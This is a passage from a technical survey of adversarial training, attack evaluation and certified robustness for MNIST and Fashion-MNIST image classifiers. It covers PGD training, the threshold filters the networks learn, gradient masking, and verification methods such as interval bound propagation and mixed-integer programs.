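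Tramèr and colleagues had also tried a random start in training, with worse results. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST over ten training runs each, varying the start and the step size separately.

| Random start for each pixel | Step size | Robust accuracy at 0.3 (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly +0.15 or −0.15 | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| Exactly +0.15 or −0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
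| Anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The first row is the older version. A start of ±0.15 followed by a step of ±0.15 can only add up to −0.3, 0 or 0.3. Wong and colleagues argue that a network trained on these values learns to resist only them, and not the values in between. The standard deviations are large because some runs succeeded and others failed badly.

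When training on FGSM examples fails, a fairly robust network drops to 0% accuracy under PGD within a couple of passes through the data, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. They produced it on CIFAR-10 by starting the attack from the original image, and also by using a step of 2ε, which pushes every pixel to the edge of its allowed range. To counter it, they run a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each pass and stop training when accuracy collapses. With this check, the two set-ups reached about 39% and 40% accuracy under PGD.

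*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes both the random start as a remedy and the explanation for why it helps. At ε = 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 radius, one-step training with a random start gave 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. According to the paper, the variety of the perturbations is not crucial, and the random start helps because it shortens the final perturbation on average, which makes the linear approximation behind FGSM more accurate.

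Length alone doesn't explain the MNIST table, though. The older method leaves about half the pixels unchanged and moves the rest by 0.3, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 5.9 before clipping to valid pixel values. The method in the last row gives about 6.9. The shorter perturbations produced much worse networks, so on MNIST the missing intermediate values probably mattered.

### What the MNIST network learned

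Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of their PGD-trained network to see how it resisted such large changes. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, it used only 3, and each of these had a single nonzero weight. A normal filter combines neighbouring pixels to detect an edge or a stroke, but a filter with one weight just multiplies each pixel by a constant. With the unit that follows it, the filter computes

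ReLU(αx − β)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a threshold. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, every pixel darker than 0.5 gives an output of zero. An attacker who brightens a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 has changed nothing that the later layers can detect.

The later layers had changed too. The second layer's weights were fairly sparse, and the last layer had learned strongly uneven biases, which favour some digits over others regardless of the image. A second network, trained from a different random start, had a similar pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that attackers can easily imitate certain digits, so the network becomes more cautious about predicting them.

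The thresholds work because of the way MNIST digits look. Suppose a program rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, with the cut at 0.5. An attacker can flip a pixel of value x only if the cut lies within reach:

|x − 0.5| ≤ ε

When pixels are rounded to 0 or 1, a perturbation of at most ε = 0.3 can change the result only for pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. Tramèr and colleagues found that in an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Six per cent of 784 pixels is about 47, so after rounding, an attacked version of an average image differs from the original in at most about 47 pixels, presumably nearly all on the edges of the strokes.

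Rounding the inputs may make adversarial training unnecessary on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues rounded the inputs to an ordinarily trained convolutional network, and its accuracy was at least 88.6% under a white-box iterative attack similar to PGD. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed. Rounding also hides the gradient from an attack, so the first network's true accuracy may be lower.

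Mądry and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They built the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image. This may be because their filters used a ReLU threshold, which removes small changes to dark pixels but passes on changes to bright ones. With the threshold at 0.5, darkening a pixel from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the output from 0.4 to 0.1, whereas rounding would return 1 in both cases.

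Thresholding also makes a network insensitive to changes that people notice. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy MNIST classifier that rounds its inputs and withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 0.5. When digits are altered so that people label them differently, the classifier still predicts the original label with high confidence.

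### Grey pixels

If thresholds explain the robustness on MNIST, adding grey pixels to the digits should reduce it. Ding and colleagues tested this by making one version of MNIST with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1, and several smoothed versions. To smooth an image, they averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a square window, then kept the brighter of the original pixel and the average. This keeps the strokes white but gives them a grey border, which is wider for larger windows. They trained a separate network on each version and tested it on the same version.

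| Version of MNIST | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy at 0.3, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothed, window of 3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| Smoothed, window of 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| Smoothed, window of 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Smoothing the digits hardly changed how difficult they were to classify, but it reduced robust accuracy by up to 12 percentage points. On rounded digits, training for robustness hardly reduced accuracy on clean images.

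Rounding away the greys might also matter because it leaves the attacker less room, since a black or white pixel can move in only one direction. Ding and colleagues removed this restriction by letting PGD push pixels below 0 and above 1. Robust accuracy stayed at 95.1% on the original digits and fell only from 98.1% to 96.1% on the rounded ones, so the lack of room explains little.

Smoothing also brings the classes closer together. To test whether this explains the difference in robust accuracy, Ding and colleagues squeezed the pixel values of the rounded and original digits towards 0.5 until the average ℓ2 distance between classes matched that of the smoothed digits. When they matched the distance for digits smoothed with a window of 5, robust accuracy was 98.5% on the rounded digits and 94.9% on the original ones, compared with 89.6% on the smoothed ones. Distance between classes therefore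 doesn't explain the difference either.

Ding and colleagues say they have no full explanation, but these results fit the threshold account well. Squeezing moved the black pixels of the rounded digits to about 0.105 and the white ones to 0.895. Both are still 0.395 away from the threshold of 0.5, so an attacker with a radius of 0.3 cannot push any of them across it. Smoothing, by contrast, puts pixels right next to the threshold.

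Fashion-MNIST images have grey pixels throughout the garment as well as at its edges. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can change a sleeve pixel of brightness 0.45 to any value from 0.15 to 0.75, and any threshold that keeps all those values on the same side would erase most of the picture. In general, a network can reliably distinguish two brightness levels of a pixel only if they differ by more than 2ε, so the range from 0 to 1 has room for two such levels at ε = 0.3 and five at ε = 0.1. Two levels are enough to draw a digit, but they lose most of the shading that distinguishes one garment from another.

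Ding and colleagues showed the effect on Fashion-MNIST by removing the greys with an edge detector, which left only the outlines of the clothes. They repeated their MNIST experiments on both the original images and the outlines. They don't state the radius next to these results, but they describe the experiments as the same, which implies 0.3. On the original images, PGD training reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 81.2%, and robust accuracy was 65.3%. On the outlines, clean accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 87.2%, and robust accuracy was 86.6%. PGD training therefore gave much higher robust accuracy on the outlines, even though they contain less information and are harder to classify without it.

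### Testing beyond the training radius

Adversarial training gives no reason to expect protection against perturbations larger than those used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and tested it over a range of radii. Its accuracy below 0.3 was at least as high as at 0.3, as it must be if the attacks are equally thorough, but it dropped sharply just above 0.3. When Croce and Hein later attacked the public version of the network at ε = 0.35, it classified only 13.8% of 1,000 test images correctly.

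Mądry and colleagues suggest that the network learned thresholds tuned to the exact training radius. If a threshold is at 0.31, raising a black pixel by 0.3 has no effect, but at ε = 0.32 an attacker can push every black pixel over it. Since most MNIST pixels are exactly black or white, hundreds can cross at the same radius. A threshold at 0.5 would have prevented this until ε was larger, but training against attacks limited to 0.3 does not favor that extra margin.

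Their CIFAR-10 network, trained at 8/255, lost accuracy more gradually beyond its training radius. Photographs contain pixels of every brightness, so a threshold would fail for a few pixels at a time. The gradual decline supports the thresholding explanation, although the two networks also differed in many other ways.

Fashion-MNIST networks can also lose their robustness quickly as the attack radius grows. The network that Durgule trained at a radius of 0.1 kept most of its accuracy under attack at that radius but very little at 0.2.

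A training radius larger than the test radius is less risky on MNIST. Wong and colleagues' PGD-trained network, trained at a radius of 0.3, kept 97.66% accuracy when tested at 0.1.

### The cost on Fashion-MNIST

Choosing a larger training radius as a precaution lowers clean accuracy only slightly on MNIST. At a radius of 0.3, it fell by 0.4 percentage points in Mądry and colleagues' experiment and by 0.1 in Ding and colleagues'. The choice is harder on Fashion-MNIST. The table combines Durgule's 2026 results with those of Ding and colleagues.

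| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Durgule) | about 86% | 72.98% | 8.35% | not tested |
| 0.2 (Durgule) | about 85% | 75.26% | 68.24% | not tested |
| 0.3 (Ding and colleagues) | 81.2% | not given | not given | 65.3% |

(Durgule's clean accuracies are estimates, obtained by dividing the robust accuracy at 0.1 by the share of originally correct images that survived the attack.)

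Durgule's comparison favours the larger training radius. Increasing it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by roughly one point and raised robust accuracy at 0.2 by 60 points. Robust accuracy at 0.1 also rose by two points, although the network trained at 0.1 should have had the advantage there. A two-point difference between two networks could easily be chance, but there is no sign that training at 0.2 reduced robust accuracy at 0.1.

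The last row needs more caution because the networks and attacks were different. Ding and colleagues tested with a single run of 40 steps of size 0.01, which can leave grey pixels short of the edge of the ball, so the 65.3% is more likely to be an overestimate than the same attack's result on digits. The loss of 11.5 points in clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack used for testing, and it is the clearest evidence that training at a radius of 0.3 substantially harms a clothing classifier.

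Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, argue that a well-chosen radius can improve clean accuracy rather than reduce it. One of their methods needs no attack. For each wrong class, it uses a linear approximation of the network's output to calculate how far a perturbation within the radius could raise that class's logit above the correct one, then trains on a loss that assumes the worst case for every class at once. They report that, with a radius of an appropriate size, their methods consistently beat ordinary training on unmodified data across several image and tabular datasets. This is compatible with the Fashion-MNIST results, because a very small radius can discourage a network from relying on accidental details of the training images, while a large one forces it to ignore details it needs.

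Adversarial training also works on classifiers other than neural networks. Yadav and colleagues derived an approximate version for kernel machines. The approximation is a convex problem, with no misleading local minima, only when there are two classes. In their comparison on 388 Fashion-MNIST images, the kernel machine trained at 8/255 was harder to fool than both the neural networks trained at the same radius and the kernel machines without adversarial training.

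### A radius for each image

All these methods apply the same radius to every training image. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, object that this radius is usually arbitrary and that some images tolerate less change than others. A clearly written 4 is far from any other digit, but a 4 with a nearly closed top may be only a small change away from a 9. Training with a radius that suits the first image could force the network to misclassify the second.

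Their alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, tries to increase each image's minimal adversarial distance dᵢ directly. It minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − dᵢ) + β · Σ (ordinary loss)

where the first sum runs over the images that the network currently classifies correctly and the second over those it gets wrong. An image contributes to the first sum until its distance reaches the cap d_max, after which the training leaves it alone. The constant β sets the balance between enlarging distances and correcting mistakes.

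This objective is closely related to the curve of robust accuracy against ε. The area under that curve from 0 to d_max is the average of the distances, with any distance above d_max counted as d_max:

∫ from 0 to d_max of RA(ε) dε = (1/N) · Σ min(dᵢ, d_max)

For correctly classified images, reducing the first sum therefore increases the area under the curve. Training at a fixed radius raises the curve at one point, while MMA training is designed to raise its average height over radii up to the cap.

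The difficulty is that dᵢ has no simple formula to differentiate. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitably small weight change which lowers the loss at the nearest adversarial example also moves the boundary further from the image. In practice, the method handles each correctly classified image in three steps:

1. Run PGD at some initial radius to find a promising direction.
2. Search along the straight line from the original image in that direction for the point where the label changes. If PGD fooled the network, the point lies closer than the PGD image; if not, the search continues further out, up to a maximum length.
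3. If the distance to that point is below d_max, train on the image at that point, with its original label.

Suppose d_max is 0.4 and the network's prediction for a digit changes at a distance of 0.12. The network trains on that digit perturbed by 0.12. If this moves the boundary to 0.15, the next round uses 0.15. Another digit in the same batch, farther from the boundary, might already be perturbed by 0.35. The network trains on misclassified images without perturbation, because it first has to learn to classify them correctly.

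Ding and colleagues also use this idea to analyse training at a fixed ε. If ε is smaller than an image's distance, training increases a lower bound on that distance. If ε is larger, training increases only an upper bound, which can rise even when the distance does not. This could help explain why training at too large a radius sometimes fails to produce a useful classifier.

"MMA Training: Direct Input Space Margin Maximization through Adversarial Training" reports that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, MMA training gave higher robust accuracy than fixed-radius training when averaged over several test radii, and that one MMA-trained network matched the best networks trained at carefully chosen fixed radii. This average favours a method designed to increase average distance, and it is a poor guide to performance at any particular radius. The distances are also estimates, because Step 2 searches along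 only one line. A closer adversarial example may exist in another direction, in which case the method trains at a larger radius than intended.

MMA training still requires choosing d_max, but that choice matters less than the choice of a fixed training radius. Ding and colleagues found that MMA training was insensitive to its settings, while fixed-radius training depended strongly on ε. A high d_max doesn't force a large perturbation on an image near the decision boundary, because the image's distance from the boundary sets the size of the perturbation.

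## Failed attacks and certified bounds

MMA training can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example because its search may miss a closer one. Every robust accuracy measured with an attack has the same weakness and is only an upper limit. A certificate removes the doubt for one image by proving that the network answers correctly throughout the ball. The lack of a certificate proves nothing, because the method of proof may be too crude. The true value therefore lies between two measurements:

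certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Wong and Kolter measured both ends of this range at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

| Network | Unmodified images | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.93% | 18.32% | 0% |
| MNIST, certified training | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training | 90.64% | 18.15% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, certified training | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |

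On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained for certification has an error of 31.63% under PGD, and no attack within the radius can raise it above 34.53%. For the 2.9% of test images between these two figures, PGD found no adversarial example, but the proof doesn't rule one out. For the ordinary networks, accuracy under the worst attack lies between 0% and about 18%, so the proofs add no information.

The zeros partly reflect how crude the proofs are on ordinary networks. Wong and Kolter could typically prove an ordinary MNIST network safe on correctly classified digits only up to a radius of about 0.007. On a different ordinary network, Croce and Hein's FAB attack needed an average perturbation of 0.066, more than nine times as large.

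### Gradient masking

The upper limit is loose if the attack is weak. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients don't lead an attack to them. Mądry and colleagues found a clear case in their own MNIST network, which they had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3. Their PGD attack under an ℓ2 limit could not find adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5.

They did not believe that the network was this robust, because ℓ2 perturbations of that size can change which digit an image shows. They therefore tried the decision boundary attack, which uses the network's predictions but not its gradients. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original while the prediction stays wrong. With 2,000 steps, it showed that the network was much less robust to ℓ2 perturbations than PGD had suggested, but still more robust than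 an ordinarily trained one.

Mądry and colleagues suspect that ℓ2 attacks fail because of the network's threshold filters, which ignore small changes to black pixels. The gradient with respect to such a pixel is zero, so an ℓ2 step, which is proportional to the gradient, does not change it. But if the filter computes ReLU(x − 0.5), raising the pixel from 0 to 0.8 would increase the output from 0 to 0.3. With an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, an attacker could do this to six black pixels at once, since √6 × 0.8 is about 1.96. Adversarial training did not prepare the network for such a change, because it exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3.

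### Searching one linear region at a time

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) measured how much standard attacks can overestimate robustness. Its attack uses the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many input regions. Within one region, finding the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label is a convex problem that can be solved efficiently. Solving it in every region would give the exact minimal distance, but there are far too many regions to do this.

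The attack therefore samples the regions. For each of the five most likely wrong labels, it finds the nearest training image that the network classifies with that label, then searches the line between that image and the original for the point where the classification changes. It then picks random points near the best adversarial example so far, mostly on the side facing the original, and solves the problem in each new region it reaches, up to 500 regions per start. It is still a white-box attack because it uses the network's weights, but it doesn't follow the gradient of the loss, so a flat loss doesn't stop it.

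Croce and colleagues tested it on the first 500 MNIST test images. The table gives the accuracies for a public version of Mądry and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network.

| ℓ2 radius | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
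| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

At a radius of 2.0, PGD with 10,000 starts, the best of the older attacks, left 53.6% of the images correctly classified, while the linear-region attack left 3.2%. PGD therefore overstated robust accuracy by at least 50.4 percentage points. At a radius of 1.5, the linear-region attack also left fewer images correctly classified than an earlier test, which, according to Croce and colleagues, took the best result of eleven attacks for each image and left 35% correct.

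A single run of PGD found some adversarial examples in Croce and colleagues' test at a radius of 3.0, unlike in Mądry and colleagues' test at 4.5. The step size may explain the difference. Croce and colleagues took steps of ε/4, or 0.75, while Mądry and colleagues took steps of only 0.1125. A longer step is more likely to carry a pixel across a threshold.

On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the attacks gave similar results. At a radius of 1.5, PGD with 10,000 starts left 10.6% of images correctly classified, the Carlini-Wagner attack 8.8% and the linear-region attack 7.8%. On a network trained against ℓ2 perturbations, PGD with 10,000 starts was sometimes the strongest. At a radius of 2.5, it left 36.6% correctly classified, compared with 41.6% for the linear-region attack. Because an attack's strength on one kind of network does not reliably predict its strength on another, a careful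 evaluation runs several attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds.

The linear-region attack was also slow, taking 150 hours to process 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor. PGD with 10,000 starts took about 18 hours for each radius, and DeepFool, the weakest attack in the table, took less than a minute.

### AutoAttack at the customary radius

AutoAttack automates this advice. Besides APGD and FAB, it includes Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, so it still works when the gradients are useless.

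De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, tested MNIST networks with a compute-intensive version of AutoAttack that used five restarts for some attacks and 5,000 queries per image for Square Attack. An adversarially trained network kept 90.5% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, close to the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues measured on their own network with 20 restarts of 100 PGD steps. The networks differ, so the results can't show which attack is stronger, but they suggest that PGD with many restarts doesn't fail badly on MNIST under the ℓ∞ limit used in training.

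### Checks that use the radius

Some failed attacks are easy to detect without a better attack, because the radius limits the possible results. Accuracy under attack should never rise as ε grows, but in DeepSec's MNIST results it rose between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.6.

An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can have higher robust accuracy at that radius than a constant guess. An attack at 0.5 that leaves 40% of the digits correctly classified has therefore missed adversarial examples as simple as a uniform grey image. The same test works under ℓ2 at a radius of 14. The test is useful even for a defence meant for a radius of 0.1, because an attack that fails at 0.5 is unlikely to be reliable at 0.1.

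Once an attack is strong enough, more steps or restarts should make almost no difference. In Mądry and colleagues' PGD tests at ε = 0.3, every increase in steps or restarts still lowered the accuracy, so their final 89.3% is unlikely to be the network's exact robust accuracy.

An estimate of robust accuracy can be far too high even if it barely changes when the attack runs for more iterations. Croce and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the ℓ∞-trained network with 10,000 iterations and again with 100,000. At an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, measured accuracy fell only from 65.2% to 64.4%, although the true robust accuracy was at most 3.2%.

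Comparing different kinds of attack can expose this problem. An attack that uses the network's gradients has more information than one that uses only its predictions, so it should do at least as well. The decision boundary attack beat PGD on Mądry and colleagues' network, which showed that the gradients were misleading. Likewise, neither FGSM nor perturbations computed on another network should beat PGD at the same radius.

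An attack that passes every check may still miss the worst image in the ball, and only a certificate can rule out a better attack.

### Interval bounds through one neuron

The simplest certificates come from interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take anywhere in the ball. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives the formulas in its 2026 account of the method. Suppose a neuron has weights wⱼ and a bias b, and its inputs lie within rⱼ of the values cⱼ. Its output before the ReLU then lies within a certain radius of a centre:

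centre = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b

radius = |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …

The ReLU then replaces any negative end of the interval with zero, and the resulting interval becomes an input to the next layer.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, 0.6 and 0.4, and a neuron A has weights 2 and −1 and no bias. Before the ReLU, the interval of A's possible outputs has centre 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and radius 3ε. At ε = 0.1, the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. At ε = 0.3, it lies between −0.1 and 1.7 before the ReLU, and between 0 and 1.7 after it.

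For this one neuron the interval is exact, since some image in the ball reaches each end. The bounds become loose when the next layer combines several neurons. Let a second neuron, B, have weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, which gives its interval a centre of 0.7 and a radius of 2ε. Suppose the network's margin is A − B + 0.3, and the answer is right when the margin is positive. The margin for the unmodified image is 0.4.

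| ε | Interval for A | Interval for B | Lowest margin by intervals | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0 to 1.70 | 0.10 to 1.30 | −1.00 | 0.10 |

The interval calculation combines the lowest value of A with the highest value of B. No image produces both, because A is lowest when the first pixel is dark and the second is bright, and B is highest when the first is bright and the second is dark. The calculated margin falls by 5ε at small radii, but the true margin falls only by ε. IBP can certify this image only up to ε = 0.08, although its minimal adversarial distance is 0.4.

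The errors accumulate from layer to layer. In a random network with four hidden layers at ε = 0.05, Wong and Kolter found that the true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85, while a layer-by-layer interval calculation gave −11.68 to 13.47, a range more than 600 times as wide. They concluded in 2018 that such bounds were of little use for robust classification.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can give useless bounds on a random network and still work well on one trained to have tight bounds. The width of the intervals depends on the weights, so training that penalises wide intervals can find weights that keep them narrow. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x − 0.5) thresholds a pixel at 0.5. At ε = 0.3, a black MNIST pixel can range from 0 to 0.3, and the unit outputs zero throughout that range, so its output interval is a single point. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified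 Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best methods for training certifiable networks now rely on IBP.

### Linear relaxations

Wong and Kolter's own method keeps track of how neurons depend on the same pixels. It needs an approximation only for unstable neurons, whose value before the ReLU can be either negative or positive within the ball. If ẑ is that value, z is the value after the ReLU, and ẑ lies between ℓ and u with ℓ < 0 < u, the method allows any z that satisfies

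z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

On a graph of z against ẑ, these conditions enclose a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. Finding the lowest margin is now a linear program, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. If the lowest margin is positive even when any point in the triangle is allowed, the image is safe.

The triangle lets z exceed its true value by at most −uℓ/(u − ℓ). For neuron A, this error is zero at ε = 0.1, where the neuron is stable, and rises to 0.094 at ε = 0.3 and 0.333 at ε = 0.4. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable and enlarges the triangle for each of them, so these bounds also loosen as ε grows. But in the two-pixel example, the linear program gives the exact margin of 0.10 at ε = 0.3, because the triangle is loose only on its upper side, which doesn't affect the lowest margin.

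Solving such a program for every image and every wrong label would take too long, so Wong and Kolter compute a slightly looser bound with one backward pass through a modified network. They then train on the highest loss that this bound allows. This may overestimate the true worst-case loss, whereas PGD training may underestimate it because the attack can miss the worst perturbation. Training their MNIST network took about five hours, which they estimate is 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

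The bound can also help detect attacks. Suppose an attacker perturbs a correctly classified image by at most ε and the network misclassifies the result. The ball of radius ε around the perturbed image then contains the original, which the network classifies differently. So if the program can prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball around an incoming image, that image can't be the result of such an attack. By flagging every image for which it finds no proof, the program would catch all successful attacks within the radius, but also flag some harmless images.

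### Exact verification

A mixed-integer program removes the error by adding a switch, a, to each unstable neuron. The switch can only be 0 or 1, and the conditions become

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u·a and z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − a)

Each ReLU has a binary switch a, and the constraints force its output z to be zero when a = 0 and to equal its input ẑ when a = 1. The solver minimizes the margin over all images in the ball and all switch settings. If the minimum is positive, the image is certified. If it is negative, the solution is an adversarial example. If the solver finishes on every image, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack both equal the true robust accuracy.

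The difficulty is the number of switches. Only unstable neurons need one, so the two-pixel network has none at ε = 0.1, one at 0.3 and two at 0.4. With k switches there are 2ᵏ settings, or about a million billion for 50 unstable neurons. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking most of them. They first try a relaxation such as the triangle, and if that is inconclusive, they split the problem in two by fixing one neuron's switch each way, then try again on both halves. A good relaxation ends many branches early, but the worst-case running time is still exponential in k.

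Whether a network can be verified exactly can depend on the radius. Wong, Rice and Kolter's exact verifier finished at ε = 0.1 but not at 0.3. At 0.1, the certified accuracy of their PGD-trained network was less than one percentage point below its accuracy under attack. Bosman and colleagues' search for the largest safe radius took hours per image, even on small undefended networks. Kaulen and colleagues note that verifiers often still cannot solve difficult cases in 2026, despite considerable progress.

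Researchers therefore still look for relaxations that prove more in a reasonable time. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares a new relaxation, SOCP-cert, with the established verifier α,β-CROWN on 300 MNIST images. The comparison uses four networks, all trained for certification at a radius of 0.3 and tested at 0.2.

| Training method | Unmodified images | PGD | SOCP-cert | α,β-CROWN |
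|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 99.00% | 86.00% | 83.33% | 81.67% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.67% | 90.00% | 88.33% | 87.33% |
| DeepPoly | 98.00% | 90.33% | 88.00% | 86.67% |
| Wong and Kolter's method | 82.00% | 62.67% | 61.67% | 61.00% |

PGD failed to fool the IBP network on 258 images. Of these, α,β-CROWN certified 245 and SOCP-cert certified 250, so the new relaxation reduced the number of undecided images from 13 to 8. Across the four networks, SOCP-cert certified two to five more images than α,β-CROWN, a consistent but small gain on a small sample.

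### Certified and adversarial training from 0.1 to 0.4

De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, certified training produced less robust networks than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on a larger set of photographs. This might be expected, because certified training uses an exaggerated worst case. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had 62.2% accuracy and the best certified one had 57.3%. On MNIST, however, certified training produced the more robust networks under ℓ∞.

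| Training method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 97.9% | 95.5% | 90.5% | 67.9% |
| Fast IBP | 98.3% | 96.8% | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.6% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 88.0% |
| IBP | 97.4% | 94.0% | 90.9% | 85.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's method | 97.4% | 93.4% | 77.6% | 19.4% |

These are accuracies under AutoAttack, not certified accuracies, and each network was trained and tested at the same radius. Fast IBP, a quicker version of interval training, had the highest accuracy at every radius. Its advantage over adversarial training grew from 0.4 points at a radius of 0.1 to 21.7 points at 0.4. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 97.6% for the largest radius compared with 99.2% for adversarial training.

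Wong and Kolter's method has tighter bounds than interval bound propagation (IBP) but did much worse at large radii. At a radius of 0.4, its clean accuracy was only 26.3%, so training had largely failed. De Bartolomeis and colleagues link such failures to unstable neurons, which become more common as the radius grows and make the bounds looser during training. But that can't explain why IBP worked better with even looser bounds. Thresholding may be part of the reason, since it makes IBP's intervals very narrow on nearly black-and-white digits. It would also explain why IBP did especially well on MNIST.

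The ℓ2 results fit this explanation. Thresholds offer little protection against large changes to a few pixels. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, adversarial training gave 96.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 90.0% for Wong and Kolter's method and 87.6% for Fast IBP.

The choice of settings can also decide which method looks best. Certified training usually mixes two losses:

κ · (loss on the unmodified image) + (1 − κ) · (highest loss that the bounds allow)

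A larger κ favours clean accuracy and a smaller one favours certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues object that researchers usually publish one setting per method, so a new method may appear better only because it was tuned more carefully or for a different balance. They tuned each method automatically over the whole range of balances. They found that many published results were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than the original papers claimed, especially at larger radii.

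No method was best in every setting. SABR, which uses PGD to choose a small box inside the ball and computes interval bounds only for that box, generally did best where clean accuracy was high. MTL-IBP, which averages the loss under attack with the loss from the interval bounds, gave stronger certificates. During training, both overestimate the worst-case loss less than pure interval training does, but the final certificate still has to cover the whole ball, including any images in it that people would label differently.

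### Certificates from a speed limit

A different kind of certificate limits how fast a network's output can change. Suppose the margin between the correct class and another class can't change by more than L times the ℓ2 distance between two images. The answer is then safe against that class whenever

margin > L · ε

With a margin of 4 and an L of 10, for example, the image is safe at any radius below 0.4. L is called a Lipschitz constant, and a program can calculate an upper bound on it from the weights, once per network. Checking an image then takes only milliseconds. But a single L has to hold for all images, so it may be much too large near any particular one.

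Each neuron in Zhang and colleagues' ℓ∞-distance networks outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored list of numbers, plus a constant. If no value in the input changes by more than ε, the triangle inequality guarantees that the output changes by at most ε. The same holds after any number of such layers, so the gap between two final scores changes by at most 2ε. An image is therefore safe if the correct class's score leads every other score by more than 0.6 at the MNIST radius of 0.3, or by more than 0.2 at the Fashion-MNIST radius of 0.1.

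*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports ℓ2 certificates for both datasets. The method certified 95.40% of MNIST test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 0.3, and 79.54% of Fashion-MNIST test images at a radius of 0.25. These results are not comparable with Wong and Kolter's 65.47% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, because an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.25, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by only about 0.009.

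Both percentages are for a network that computes with exact real numbers. Actual programs use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. A program may therefore give two images different labels even when the exact calculation proves that the labels must match. After Murray allowed for the worst possible rounding in the common 32-bit format, the certified share fell from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 79.54% to 78.47% on Fashion-MNIST. Measuring some of the rounding with a more precise copy of the network raised the Fashion-MNIST share to 79.08%.

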